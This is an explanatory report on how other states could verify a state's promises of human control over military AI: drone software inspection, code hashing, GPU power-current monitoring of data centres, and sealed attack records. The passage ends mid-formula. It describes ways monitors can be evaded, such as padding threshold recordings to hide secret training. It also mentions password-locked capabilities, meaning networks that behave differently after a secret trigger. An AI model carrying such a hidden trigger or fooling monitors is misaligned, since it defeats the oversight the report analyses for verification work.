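# Direct and indirect verification of state commitments on military AI

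## What separates verification from self-reporting

In arms control, verification means gathering and analysing information to judge whether a state keeps its obligations. Governments have done this for decades with missiles, warheads and chemical plants. They now also make promises about how their armed forces will use artificial intelligence, some in the non-binding Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, and some in talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. These promises mostly concern software and how people use it, which cannot be counted by satellite.

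Suppose a state promises that a human will decide on every attack. This rules out using any weapon autonomously, meaning that the weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. A drone whose software finds a vehicle might wait for an operator to approve the strike in one setting and fire on its own in another, and the airframe, camera and warhead can be identical in both. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021), a paper for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, calls this the problem of invisibility, because algorithms leave no outward marks and an observer therefore struggles to tell whether a human or a machine controls a given function.

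Another government could check whether a state is keeping its promise on military AI by asking it, reading its published doctrine, listening to its radio traffic, taking apart a crashed drone, or sending engineers to inspect the code. The information from these methods varies greatly in value.

### The vocabulary

The usual definition of verification comes from a report by a panel of government experts for the United Nations (2007), which describes it as "the collection, collation and analysis of information" to judge "whether a party is complying with its obligations". Verification therefore requires both collecting facts and checking them against a rule.

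The rule being verified need not come from a treaty. In his foreword to an earlier expert study for the United Nations (1995), Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali explained that its members had widened an older definition of verification, which was tied to specific agreements, to include any commitment that parties undertake and then seek to have verified. This matters for military AI, where many commitments are political and not legally binding. The wider definition still requires that the parties want verification, so it barely covers a minister's public promise of human control if nobody is invited to check it.

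*Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, and VERTIC, a London research centre, defines monitoring as the means by which verifiers obtain information, whether through devices or inspectors, on site or from a distance. Woolf's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011), a report for the US Congress, describes the stages that follow. Analysts sort and interpret the data, then political leaders evaluate whether the result amounts to a violation and decide how to respond. Woolf treats evaluation as political because treaty language may be vague and the data always leave some doubt. The UN panel of 2007 likewise held that an international body may do the checking, but the states parties bear ultimate responsibility for the judgement.

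A recorder in the drone's control station would do the monitoring. Analysts might find from its data that an operator pressed "approve" two seconds after each target appeared. Whether that counts as "a human decides" is a matter of evaluation, and two honest foreign ministries could disagree.

Transparency means making information open. A confidence-building measure is a step that a state takes, alone or by agreement, to dispel uncertainty about its military activities, such as giving notice of an exercise. A defence ministry practises transparency when it publishes its targeting doctrine, and takes a confidence-building measure when it briefs a rival's officers on the doctrine to reassure them. Both can provide information for verification, but the officers can be reassured without judging whether the state keeps its commitments or learning what its drone crews do in combat.

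Enforcement begins after a state has been judged to be in breach of its commitments. Lang (1995) describes verification as an external check of facts that does not yet deal with the consequences of a failure to comply. UNIDIR and VERTIC define enforcement as the power to coerce a state into compliance through political pressure, sanctions or force, and attribute it only to the UN Security Council. A state that proves a rival's violation may therefore have no way to stop it.

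Mittelsteadt points out that computer scientists also use "verification" to mean analysing whether software behaves as expected. A ministry may truthfully report that it has "verified" its targeting software in this sense. But a drone designed to fire without human approval would pass this test if it did so reliably, even if the state had promised to require approval.

### How good a check has to be

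Paul Nitze, an American arms control negotiator and former deputy secretary of defence, gave the best-known test for verification. If the other side broke a treaty in a militarily significant way, the United States should detect the breach "in time to respond effectively and thereby deny the other side the benefit". UNIDIR and VERTIC use nearly the same test, a reasonable chance of detecting a militarily significant violation in time to act, and add that certainty is neither achievable nor necessary. Nitze likewise claimed "high confidence, not perfect confidence", as quoted by Woolf, when he testified in 1988 for the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned a class of American and Soviet land-based missiles.

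American officials disagreed about how much cheating a treaty could tolerate. In the 1970s they called a treaty "adequately verifiable" if they could catch militarily significant violations in time. According to Woolf, the Reagan administration found this standard too lax because it ignored violations that were politically damaging but posed no military risk, and it demanded "effective verification" instead. Woolf adds that the two standards looked much alike once officials had to defend an actual treaty before the Senate.

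Nitze's standard is a poor fit for the promise about human decisions. A forbidden missile force takes factories, bases and time, and each of these gives the other side a chance to notice. A drone unit could switch off the approval step for an afternoon and then switch it back on. The "militarily significant" test also fits badly, because a single strike without a human decision breaks a promise about *every* attack but doesn't shift the balance of power. Caughley's *Nuclear Disarmament Verification*, a survey for UNIDIR, reports the arms control scholar Jozef Goldblat's view that most people care about the effect of a violation and accept that small ones will escape notice, while others regard any deviation as intolerable and insist on total verifiability. Nitze's standard can satisfy a general who worries about a rival's drone swarms, but probably not a humanitarian lawyer who worries about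 the people in one wrongly identified car.

UNIDIR and VERTIC argue that even low levels of verification deter cheating, because a state considering it cannot be sure of going unnoticed. They also argue that discovering a violation afterwards still helps other states respond.

How well a commitment can be verified also depends on its wording. The 2007 panel listed precise language among the things on which detection depends, and recommended that states define their commitments so that they can be verified. The words "every attack" help because a single exception is a violation. The handbook by UNIDIR and VERTIC explains that a complete ban is almost always easier to verify than a numerical limit for this reason, which is partly why the INF negotiators chose zero missiles. But finding the drone doesn't prove a violation, as finding a banned missile did, because the promise forbids only a way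 of using the weapon.

### Who produced the evidence

The UN definition of verification covers information from any source. For commitments about software, though, the source matters so much that it makes sense to classify checks by it.

Direct verification relies on evidence that the verifier collects or authenticates itself, through access that the inspected state grants. Mittelsteadt proposes, for example, that inspectors examine the part of a drone's software that releases the weapon and trace its instructions back to a human source. Indirect verification relies on the state's own account of its conduct, such as a declaration, a published doctrine or an answer to a questionnaire. Independent observation needs no permission from the state and uses evidence such as satellite images, intercepted signals or the wreck of a drone. Arms control experts call the government-run version "national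 technical means", and Woolf notes that the United States and Russia would operate theirs with or without a treaty.

Direct verification, indirect verification and self-reporting overlap. The 1991 START treaty on long-range nuclear weapons obliged each side to uncover its missile silos on request so that the other's satellites could look in, which meant that observation from outside depended on the observed state's cooperation. Declarations are also part of both verification and self-reporting. Under an inspection system like that of the Chemical Weapons Convention, Caughley writes, states declare their materials and sites, and inspectors then visit to verify the declarations directly. Under the Moscow Treaty of 2002, Woolf writes, the United States and Russia each declared how many deployed warheads counted, but neither had the means to confirm the other's figure, so these declarations remained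 self-reports.

Donald Rumsfeld, then the US defence secretary, told the Senate that neither side had an interest in evading the Moscow Treaty because it only wrote down cuts that both had already announced. This is a serious argument for trusting a state's own report, but it holds only while the state has no reason to cheat. A state that has committed to keeping its weapons under human control can gain such a reason in the middle of a war. If an enemy jams the radio link, a drone that needs human approval cannot fire, so the state has a reason to let it fire without approval.

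A short test sorts most of the evidence: who produced it, and could a cheating state have produced the same evidence? The part about cheating has some simple arithmetic behind it. A piece of evidence changes the odds that a state keeps its promise by the ratio

P(evidence | state keeps the promise) / P(evidence | state cheats).

Suppose a government thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that its rival is keeping its promise, and the rival then publishes a doctrine that requires human approval. If every honest state would publish such a doctrine, and so would 95 in 100 cheats, the government's confidence rises only to about 51 per cent. Now suppose the rival's firing software passes an inspection that every honest state would pass but only 20 in 100 cheats would. The government's confidence rises from 50 to about 83 per cent. The figures are invented, but they show why a large number of documents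 may persuade a sceptical government less than one short inspection of the software. They also show that an inspection every cheat can pass provides no evidence of compliance, whoever carries it out.

Not all writers use "indirect" to mean relying on the state's own account. In the literature on agreements to limit AI development, the word often describes how a measurement works. The *Summary* of such proposals from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California uses "indirect methods" for attempts to infer what computer chips are doing from their power draw, network traffic and other outward signs. Classified by who supplies the data, the same measurement could be direct or indirect. A power meter provides direct verification if inspectors install and read it themselves, but indirect verification if the state reads it and sends in the numbers. Still, the weakness MIRI sees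 in these methods is the one the test is meant to find, since a determined cheat may be able to disguise the signs.

### Four awkward cases

Suppose a state invites foreign officers to a weapons test, where they watch an operator study the screen, approve the target and fire. This is direct verification, but only of the test. The host chose the drone, the range and the day, and a cheating state would stage the same test. UNIDIR and VERTIC distinguish an observer, who watches passively, from an inspector, who may intrude and ask unwelcome questions, and they warn that a violator may use a verification system to claim a "clean bill of health". Inviting observers has worked when the question was about the event itself. In the 1986 Stockholm agreement, the United States, the Soviet Union and European states, among others, agreed to invite observers from the opposing alliance to certain military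 exercises to confirm that the exercises were not a threat, which people on the ground could see. Officers at a weapons test cannot see how a crew will set its drones a year later.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to examine whether they may lawfully use a new weapon. A government might show the resulting confidential review to a close ally, which could confirm that the file is authentic. The check is indirect because the file is still the state's own account. The review is better evidence than a press release, because the lawyers wrote it for their own ministry and a government that wanted to deceive its ally would have had to plan ahead and keep a second set of files. However, the ally may not want to find fault, and it can hardly publish what it read, so the rest of the world learns nothing from the check.

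When an enemy captures a drone and takes it apart, the evidence is independent of the drone's owner, who had no chance to prepare it. But the captor did have that chance and has a strong motive to accuse the owner, so other governments should also ask whether a lying captor could have produced the same photographs and code extracts. A neutral laboratory that examined the wreck itself would settle more. Even then, the wreck would mainly show what the drone was able to do. A chip and a program that can pick targets unaided do not prove that any commander let them do so, which is what the state's promise concerns.

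The last case is a national auditor who checks the defence ministry. An audit office may have a right to files that no foreign inspector would see, and for the country's own parliament its work comes close to direct verification. To a foreign government, however, the auditor is part of the state under suspicion, and the audit report is a form of self-reporting. How much the report proves depends on the auditor's independence. If the government can dismiss the auditor at will, a cheating state could easily obtain a favourable report. If it cannot, the ministry would have to deceive the auditor or win the auditor over, which is harder.

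### How past agreements provide for checks

Arms control agreements rely on these kinds of checking to very different degrees. Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, went through 128 agreements from the years 1817 to 2021 in a database at Uppsala University and found four levels of oversight:

- Verified: an independent body, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, has rights of access and can confirm what states say.
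- Self-reported: states report on their own conduct and nobody checks.
- Consultation: parties can raise concerns with one another, without any binding mechanism.
- None.

For the promise about human decisions, the top level might mean inspectors with a right to see attack records. A yearly statement by the defence ministry would count as self-reporting, and a meeting where a rival may ask about a particular strike would count as consultation. The bottom level would be the promise alone.

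The lowest level holds the most agreements, with nearly 40 per cent having no oversight at all. (The article's heading refers to 40 per cent of regulated weapons, but the figure counts agreements.) Wan and colleagues add that new agreements with verification almost ceased after the 1990s, and they interpret the lack of oversight in the 40 per cent as a political choice. That is surely right for some agreements, but the Moscow Treaty lacked verification provisions partly because one party saw no need for them, and the 2007 United Nations panel expressly allowed that states which cannot verify with confidence may still go ahead by other appropriate means. An agreement with no oversight provisions may also cover things that satellites can observe anyway, but satellites cannot observe software.

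The 40 per cent is best treated as a rough measure, because the figures come from a two-day research sprint in April 2026 and a share of agreements gives a minor text the same weight as a major one. The scale also does not capture what states do with the rights they have. The 2007 panel found that states routinely carry out challenge inspections, which let them demand access to a suspicious site, under some agreements but rarely or never under others. An agreement can therefore count as verified because of an inspection right that its parties do not use.

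## What inspecting the weapon itself could show

If a state lets foreign inspectors open one of its armed drones, the parts alone cannot show whether the drone leaves the decision to attack to a human, as the state promised. The inspectors have to find out what happens between the software recognising a vehicle and the mechanism that releases the munition opening, and whether that mechanism can open before an operator approves.

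The answer depends on the drone's software, which the state can change after the inspectors leave. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) calls this the software update problem. If the drone has a setting for each mode, the state can switch modes without an update.

Mittelsteadt had drones like this in mind when he made his proposals in 2021, and he divided them in the same way. Some establish what a weapon can do on the day of the inspection, and others, which he calls sustained verification, aim to reveal any later change. He offers all of them as possibilities for engineers to examine, and he assumes that a cheat with enough will and money could get around each one.

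### Tracing the firing command

Mittelsteadt observes that a drone's software is divided into separate subsystems for sensing, navigation, communication, targeting and firing, which an operating system coordinates. An inspector who only wants to know who can fire therefore needs to see only the firing subsystem and whatever sends it commands. Many experts had assumed that inspectors would need to see all of a weapon's software, because any part they had not read might hide a program that controls the trigger. States would be unlikely to agree to this, and inspectors could not make sense of so much code.

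He therefore divides the weapon into two kinds of zone. A quarantine zone stays closed. It may hold the operating system and anything else the state wants to hide, and the inspectors must assume that AI is running inside it. A verification zone is open to the inspectors, and the state keeps its secret technology out of it. On a drone, the fuel management system would go into a quarantine zone and the weapon release into a verification zone.

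The inspectors then read the release software to check whether it contains any AI, and trace every input to the release mechanism back to its source. The drone fails if a command can arrive from a quarantine zone, because an AI there could be sending it. It passes if commands can arrive only through open subsystems that contain no AI and lead back to a human.

A manufacturer can make it possible for a weapon to pass inspection by leaving an air gap, meaning no physical connection, between the closed parts and the release mechanism. Or it can route all commands through what Mittelsteadt calls a verification checkpoint, a program that rejects commands from unauthorised senders and is short enough for an inspector to read in full. The checkpoint can also let a navigation AI send target coordinates to the weapon while blocking any instruction from it to fire.

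A pass is strong evidence about the inspected drone on that day. It bears directly on the promise and does not require anyone to understand how the onboard AI works. But Harack and colleagues point out that an automated system elsewhere could send the signal to fire. The inspectors would trace the command to the radio and the operator's channel, with a computer at the other end. The verification zone would therefore have to include the control station, and perhaps whatever the station is connected to. Cheating this way has a drawback, since the drone must stay in contact with the remote system and an enemy can jam the link. Some drones avoid jamming by trailing a fibre-optic cable.

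The check also cannot show the quality of the human decision. With a selective checkpoint, an AI could choose the target and send the coordinates, leaving the operator only a button to press. The drone would pass even if the operator pressed the button with little thought.

Mittelsteadt acknowledges that manufacturers have not built today's weapons this way. The weapons' subsystems are often too interconnected to divide into zones, and a checkpoint may slow the weapon down, so he expects manufacturers to adopt the design gradually, in new models. Harack and colleagues judge that showing strict limits on what the AI can control is technically possible, but they doubt that states would tolerate the inspection. They cite no trial on an actual weapon, and add that inspectors would have to repeat the demonstration in some way for every device of that class.

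### Looking for AI chips

Inspectors could also examine only the hardware, without reading the code. AI software runs best on chips that do many simple, low-precision calculations at once and have fast access to memory. Mittelsteadt argues that if the firing subsystem has no such chip and no connection to a part that has one, an AI probably does not control it. This check would be easier for a state to accept than a code inspection, because an inspector who glances at a chip learns little about its design, while one who reads code learns everything in it. He recommends the check as a first pass to decide which weapons need closer scrutiny.

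But the absence of an AI chip proves little, because ordinary processors can also run AI software, only more slowly. Mittelsteadt accepts that they may be enough for a small drone. He expects large, fast and expensive weapons to need specialised chips, and cites a 2019 McKinsey forecast that one type of these would make up 70 per cent of the chips in AI systems within five years. Even if that is right, he warns, more efficient software could bring AI back to ordinary processors.

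Finding an AI chip in a drone proves little about whether it attacks without human approval, because a drone that always waits for approval may use one to navigate or to mark vehicles on the operator's screen. A search for chips would suit a different promise, such as keeping AI out of a class of weapons altogether.

Harack and colleagues describe a stricter version, in which the state shows that the drone lacks the computing power, memory or electrical supply for full autonomy. Unlike a check on code, this check would remain valid after a software update, because an update cannot add a processor. But the state would have to build deliberately limited drones, and lower the limit whenever programmers found a way to do the same work with less computing. Neither study reports a trial in which inspectors sorted real drones by their chips, and Mittelsteadt leaves engineers to work out how inspectors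 would recognise an AI chip among so many designs.

### Hashing the approved code

After approving a drone's software, inspectors need a way to recognise it later without taking a copy home. They can use a hash, a short code computed from a file. Mittelsteadt's example is the King James version of Genesis, whose 39,808 words a common hash function turns into 64 characters. The same text always gives the same characters, changing one letter gives quite different ones, and nobody can work back from the characters to the text. Inspectors could hash all the software, or only the verification zone, and compare the result at the next visit. Mittelsteadt also imagines an onboard device that periodically hashes the code and broadcasts the result, which would make the check almost continuous.

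The mathematics is the most mature part of all these proposals, and their weak points are elsewhere. Mittelsteadt notes that Bitcoin relies on the same kind of function, which nobody has broken despite the money at stake.

A matching hash proves that the code is the same as before, so it cannot reveal anything the first inspection missed. If the drone's software computes its own hash, an altered version could return the old number from memory, so inspectors need to use their own equipment or a part of the drone that the state cannot tamper with. A hash also cannot detect changes outside the files it covers. If the choice between "wait for approval" and "fire at will" is a setting stored elsewhere, the approved code contains both modes and gives the same hash in either. Inspectors could include the settings in the hash, but then every legitimate change of map or mission would produce a mismatch.

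Updates cause a similar problem. Harack and colleagues observe that they are common and can be frequent. Each one changes the hash, so inspectors would have to return to check whether the new version still requires approval. If inspectors visited rarely, the state would often be running unchecked software for ordinary reasons, and it could hide a violation among the routine updates.

A fleet adds simple arithmetic. If a fraction *f* of a large fleet carries altered software and inspectors hash *n* drones chosen at random, their chance of finding at least one altered drone is

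1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

Inspectors who check 20 drones have about an 88 per cent chance of finding an altered one if one drone in ten is altered, and about an 18 per cent chance if one in a hundred is. They would probably notice a policy of cheating but miss cheating by a single unit. The formula also assumes a surprise visit, because with a day's notice the state could reload the approved version on every drone.

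Harack and colleagues have looked for ways to tie an approved AI model more firmly to the drone that carries it. In the design they consider least speculative, both sides watch as the model is loaded into the drone at a special facility. The drone encrypts the model with a key that exists only in its own hardware, and the inspectors record a fingerprint of the encrypted model. They can later take another fingerprint from the drone, perhaps even from a wreck, and compare the two without ever seeing the model. Nobody is known to have built the hardware or the facility, and Harack and colleagues guess that doing so might take several years of concentrated work. A more radical design would permanently tie one model to one device, but this would rule out updates, which few armed forces would accept while their enemies were updating every week.

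Mittelsteadt also suggests obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that it still runs but is hard to understand. Inspectors could keep the scrambled code itself and compare it line by line. When he wrote, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA estimated that the best techniques took about a day to crack, so he ranked obfuscation below hashing.

### Monitoring electromagnetic emissions

Electronic devices give off faint radiation, known as Van Eck radiation, in patterns that depend on the code they are running. Mittelsteadt proposes attaching a sensor to an approved drone. The sensor would first record the patterns that the approved software produces, and would later alert inspectors to any other pattern. The inspectors would then return to look for the cause.

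He does not expect the sensor to read the drone's software, because several programs run at once, their signals overlap, and the leaked information is machine code specific to one processor. He sees this limit as an advantage, since a state might accept a sensor that detects change without revealing what changed.

This proposal has some experimental support. In a DARPA-funded study published in 2019, researchers used electromagnetic signals to detect malware in small embedded computers more than 99 per cent of the time. Mittelsteadt concludes that the same process could detect forbidden changes "with certainty beyond a reasonable doubt", but the experiment doesn't justify that much confidence. An intruder adds malware to a machine whose owner wants to find it, whereas a state that wants to cheat owns the drone and can spend months making the forbidden version look like the approved one. Mittelsteadt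 also notes that emissions change as chips wear out, that power lines and radar jammers interfere, and that a neural network's emissions may vary with the data it processes.

The method could also fail to verify human control, because a drone that waits for approval may differ from one that doesn't by a single instruction among millions. A sensor that easily detects a new program could miss this difference. Harack and colleagues called the method very speculative in 2025. They thought it unclear whether it could identify the software running in an AI weapon, especially if a state was trying to deceive the inspectors, and noted that it works only while the drone is switched on.

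### A missile measurement that worked

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a precedent from the INF Treaty, which banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25. The two looked identical from the outside, but their warheads were arranged differently. Because nuclear warheads emit neutrons, inspectors used radiation detectors to compare the missiles' neutron signatures and tell them apart, with little disruption to the base.

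The measurement worked because the neutrons came from the part that distinguished the banned missile. A crew could not temporarily turn one missile into the other by loading a file. Trained people on either side could also check the result, a physical quantity, against an agreed standard. The treaty had other safeguards, including resident inspectors at missile factories. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that on-site inspections under the American-Soviet and later American-Russian treaties mostly involved simple measurement, which the two sides combined with satellites and declarations.

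He also found no known major failure in the strongest of these systems. That record is good but limited, since it includes at most a few known attempts at serious cheating. Weaker systems did fail. International nuclear inspectors focused on declared plants and repeatedly missed secret ones, and Iraq came close to building a bomb despite inspections. The missile inspectors could at least assume that a banned missile would still be banned at their next visit.

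Fujimoto and Benz, of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, argue that AI has no equivalent of the neutron measurement, because no method can detect a harmful outcome before it happens and produce evidence that experts accept as they accept a radiation reading. Their argument is convincing about how an AI will behave, but less so as an objection to verification zones, where inspectors check whether one part of a drone can send commands to another. Two engineers from hostile countries can examine the same wiring and agree on whether there is an air gap. But their inspection cannot show that the gap will remain after they leave.

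### Reading a model's weights

A neural network consists largely of weights, numbers that training adjusts until the network does its task well. Small networks have thousands of weights and the largest have many billions. No single weight means "vehicle" or "do not fire", so an inspector with the complete file can run the network but cannot read it like ordinary code. Mittelsteadt counts this among the main reasons AI is so hard to inspect, which is why he designed his zones so that nobody has to inspect it.

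Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to translate a network's weights into parts and concepts that humans can understand. Fujimoto and Benz judge that these methods are too immature to give conclusive evidence that AI experts everywhere would accept. They cite a review from 2024, which is old for this field, and universal acceptance is a demanding standard, since the neutron measurement only had to satisfy two governments. Still, an arms control inspector needs more than a plausible interpretation, because the other side may have trained the network to mislead. Harack and colleagues mention password-locked capabilities, which stay hidden until the network receives a particular input. A drone's software could behave properly in every test and differently after a secret signal, and inspectors would have to find that hidden behavior in the weights without knowing the signal.

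How much the network's weights matter depends on what the state promised. For example, a drone might use a network to recognise vehicles and a few lines of ordinary code to check whether the operator has approved an attack. An inspector who wants to know whether approval is necessary can read those lines and ignore the weights. If the state had promised that its drones would never attack ambulances, the weights would matter a great deal, because the network decides what counts as an ambulance. They would also matter for a promise of human control if one network did everything from reading the camera image to releasing the weapon. There would then be no separate approval step to inspect, and the inspector would have to examine the weights, which nobody can yet interpret with confidence.

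### Why data centres look easier

Direct verification looks more promising for data centres, the large buildings where companies and governments train AI models and run the biggest ones, than for weapons. Harack and colleagues rated several kinds of agreement twice, once as if states introduced them today and once as if they did so after five years of serious work. The rating rises from "no" to "yes" for rules on data-centre computations, but only from "very limited" to "limited" for rules on AI-enabled weapons. These are expert judgements based on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, such as that an agreement would have to cover military secrets.

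Their plan keeps inspectors away from the data. While a data centre runs, its chips or equipment added to its network produce cryptographic commitments, short codes that fix what the data and software were without revealing them. The operator later brings the actual data to a neutral data centre that both sides have built and guard together. Programs there confirm that the data match the commitments, test whether the computation obeyed the rules, and release only the verdict. The chip-based route could start soon because some leading chips already have suitable security features. By their estimate, a crash programme could cover a few key data centres in about a year. They are less sure about the neutral data centre, which most of the plan depends on, because it is not yet clear that anyone can make one secure enough.

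*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) from the research institute RAND, proposes six largely independent layers of checks, all of which a state would have to defeat in order to cheat. The three technical layers are security features inside the chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, and sensors that measure such things as power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and the work of intelligence agencies. Baker, Kulp and colleagues drew on 18 expert interviews and found a plausible answer to every difficulty they identified, but they expect that states could get around the technical layers until engineers have done much more work. The layers that rely on people need less preparation, but their value depends on how many insiders know of the cheating and how loyal they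 are.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests one of the sensor ideas in the laboratory, using a current probe clamped to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200, a chip widely used for AI. In the test scenario, an operator declares that the chip only answers users' queries or stands idle, but secretly uses it to train a model. The verifier records the chip's current during the declared work, and a program learns the usual patterns from these recordings, without any recordings of model training. The program then scores each five-second stretch by how unusual it is and raises an alarm when three out of five consecutive stretches exceed a threshold. The method follows the same logic as Mittelsteadt's dictionary of approved patterns, but uses electric current instead of radiation.

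Kimpson collected 23.4 hours of recordings with a language model of 168 million weights, tiny by current standards. He disguised training in five ways, such as alternating it with honest work or running both at once. The program flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the stretches that contained training. On a separate test day, it detected all 188 training episodes that he had hidden among the answers to queries, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. The shortest episode lasted about five seconds.

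It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours and answered queries for less than half an hour, so the false alarm rate for a busy chip is still uncertain. If the same rate held for 10,000 chips with a probe on each, inspectors would get more than a thousand false alarms an hour and would need some way to combine them.

When Kimpson left idle time out of the recordings, the program raised an alarm for 99.97 per cent of the time that the chip later stood idle, which a verifier would notice at once. When he included idle time in the recordings that set the threshold, but not in those the program learned from, the threshold rose so high that the program raised no alarms and missed all 188 episodes. An operator could cause a similar failure on purpose. Adding a minute and a half of training to about half an hour of threshold recordings completely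 hid one kind of secret training. The program still caught ordinary undisguised training, so a verifier who tested it with an obvious example would have concluded that it worked.

Kimpson therefore advises verifiers to witness the recordings, spread them over several days and test the monitor with disguised training that closely resembles the declared work. He did not test an operator who adapts to the detector, and he used one chip, while a large training run uses thousands. He reports that in two other studies from 2026, programs trained on labelled examples of training were 97 and 98 per cent accurate in ordinary conditions, but their detection rate for some unfamiliar disguises fell to between 43 and 88 per cent. In one of the studies, an additional test raised it back to at least 98 per cent.

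### Why this does not reach the drone

These methods depend on the scale of the computing. Training a large AI model takes thousands of expensive chips running for months, in buildings with heavy power lines and a network that inspectors can tap. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to computing on this scale. They note that small uses could fall within the sensors' margin of error, and that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military purposes. For example, a state could train software to recognise vehicles from the air using too few chips for such an agreement to count. It could then run the software on a single chip in each drone.

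Monitoring is also much harder on a drone, which flies away and may keep radio silence. A device that reported on the drone's software from the front could help an enemy find it. The state would have to let the inspectors record every permitted way of operating the drone, in all the conditions in which it might fight, since Kimpson's results show that an incomplete set of recordings can cause problems.

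The larger difference is in what the rules cover. A rule about a data centre usually concerns what its chips compute, for example whether they are training a model above a certain size. Training draws current in a different pattern from answering queries, so the forbidden activity leaves a physical trace. A promise of human control concerns whether a person had to approve the strike before the weapon fired, and the computation can be the same either way.

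Data-centre checks can still cover some military AI. A headquarters might use a very large model to analyse intelligence or propose targets, and that model would run on many chips in a fixed place. Baker and colleagues list limits on large models specialised for military purposes among the rules their methods might one day verify. Such a check could show which model the headquarters was running, but not what officers did with the targets it proposed.

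Harack and colleagues divide the life of an AI weapon into developing the model, installing it in the device and activating it in the field. Data-centre verification can cover development if the state does the work in a monitored data centre. Hashes and hardware fingerprints are attempts to cover installation. At activation, a commander decides whether the drone must wait for approval. Checking that decision requires evidence from the attack itself, such as hashed records that the state opens to inspectors afterwards.

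## How attack records could be checked afterwards

A recording of an attack could show whether a person approved it, which an inspector who examines the drone beforehand cannot know. But the attacking state makes the recording and could edit it before showing it to anyone. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, then members of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, proposed a way for a state to keep its recordings to itself while other states can still detect later changes.

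In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud (2014) had in mind a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons but allow remotely controlled ones, with an international body to check compliance. Gubrud considered it virtually impossible to prove that a drone's software lacks an autonomous mode, and therefore argued that the treaty body should instead check whether an accountable person decided on each use of force.

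### From the control station to the treaty body

Suppose an operator sees a vehicle on the screen, selects it and orders a drone to fire a missile. The control station records the video and other data the operator saw, the commands the console received, and a video of the operator's hands on the controls. It also records codes that identify the operator and the responsible commander. Gubrud and Altmann suggest keeping these codes in physical keys. Each person would have to guard their key, and the weapon would not work without the keys. The relevant recording runs from just before the operator selects the target to shortly after the order to fire.

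A device called a glass box then computes a hash of this recording, the same kind of short code that inspectors could use to recognise approved software. It stores the hash with the time of the order to fire. The device is called a glass box because the design of its hardware and software can be public.

A second glass box on the drone detects the launch through its own sensor, a signal from the weapon, or both. It stores the time of the launch and a hash of the drone's own data. Immediately afterwards, the control station sends its hash and time stamp to the drone over the ordinary radio link, and the drone's glass box stores them too. This shows that this drone was in contact with that control station around the time of the attack.

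The operator's order has to come before the drone's shot. An order given at 14:03:07.2 could have caused a shot at 14:03:07.9, but not one at 14:03:06.5. The clocks recording the two events therefore have to agree to within less than the delay between them, which may be a fraction of a second.

Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, updated the scheme and divided the data between the state and the treaty body:

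| Data | Who holds them | When the treaty body gets them |
|---|---|---|
| Full recordings from the control station and the drone | The state | Months later, and only for attacks it asks about |
| Hashes and times | The glass boxes, then the treaty body | At regular inspections, or through a secure connection |

At the inspections, the treaty body would also check that the glass boxes work and that the state has installed them properly. Altmann expects it to wait some months, but probably not much more than a year, before asking for the full recording of an attack, so that the contents no longer affect the fighting. The body could choose attacks at random or because something looked suspicious, such as a reaction too fast for a human or a swarm that split into more groups than the state could plausibly have operators for.

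The state then hands over the recording and the treaty body computes its hash. If the result matches the hash it collected earlier, the recording hasn't changed since the glass box sealed it. A mismatch shows that the recording has changed but not where or why, so the treaty body can't tell from the hash alone whether a disk was damaged or someone doctored the video.

The treaty body's register contains the times of attacks as well as hashes, so anyone who stole it could see when and how often each control station attacked. An enemy might find this useful if the data were recent. Gubrud and Altmann write that a thief would get only "strings of gibberish", but that is true only of the hashes.

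### A seal on the state's own evidence

This scheme mixes direct verification with self-reporting. The state films its own operators with its own cameras and keeps the footage. But the treaty body holds a hash of the footage, which it collected through access the state granted, and can use the hash to check that the footage has not been altered.

The hash proves only that the film is the one that went into the glass box, so a state could still cheat by putting in a fake. It would have to fake the evidence before or during the attack, for every attack it wanted to hide, because it would not know which ones the treaty body would choose to check. Faking a video is much easier for a ministry that releases it a year after an accusation, since the ministry knows what it has to disprove and has had a year to edit.

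The protection begins only when the hash leaves the state's control. Until the next inspection, the glass box sits on a military base, and technicians who managed to open it could replace both the recording and its hash. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses a similar problem with AI chips, some of which can already prove to a distant customer what software they are running. According to the paper, there is still a substantial, though narrowing, gap between this commercial protection and protection that would withstand a state with physical access to the chip. More frequent downloads would give the state less time to tamper, but also make the register more sensitive.

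States would also have to trust the hash function. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025), a proposal for monitoring warheads without revealing secrets about them, notes that Russia may prefer a Russian function and the United States an American one. Using both at once solves this, and is safe as long as one remains secure. Glass boxes could also use two functions.

An honest state could use the records to refute false accusations. Gubrud and Altmann imagined that the state would reveal only selected details of the attack. A single hash of the whole recording would not allow this, because the treaty body would need the whole recording to recompute the hash. The state would have to hash the parts separately, so that it could hand over the film of the operator's hands and withhold the drone's camera images. The warhead proposal also uses zero-knowledge proofs, which show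 that data obey a rule without revealing the data. Such a proof might show that the order came before the launch, but not that the operator had thought about it.

### How many recordings to request

Suppose a state has recorded 1,000 attacks, and 10 of them broke the rule because no person approved them. Suppose also that an examiner who sees one of these 10 recordings will always recognise the violation. If *N* is the number of attacks and *K* the number of violations, a random sample of *n* recordings contains at least one violation with probability

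1 − C(*N* − *K*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*),

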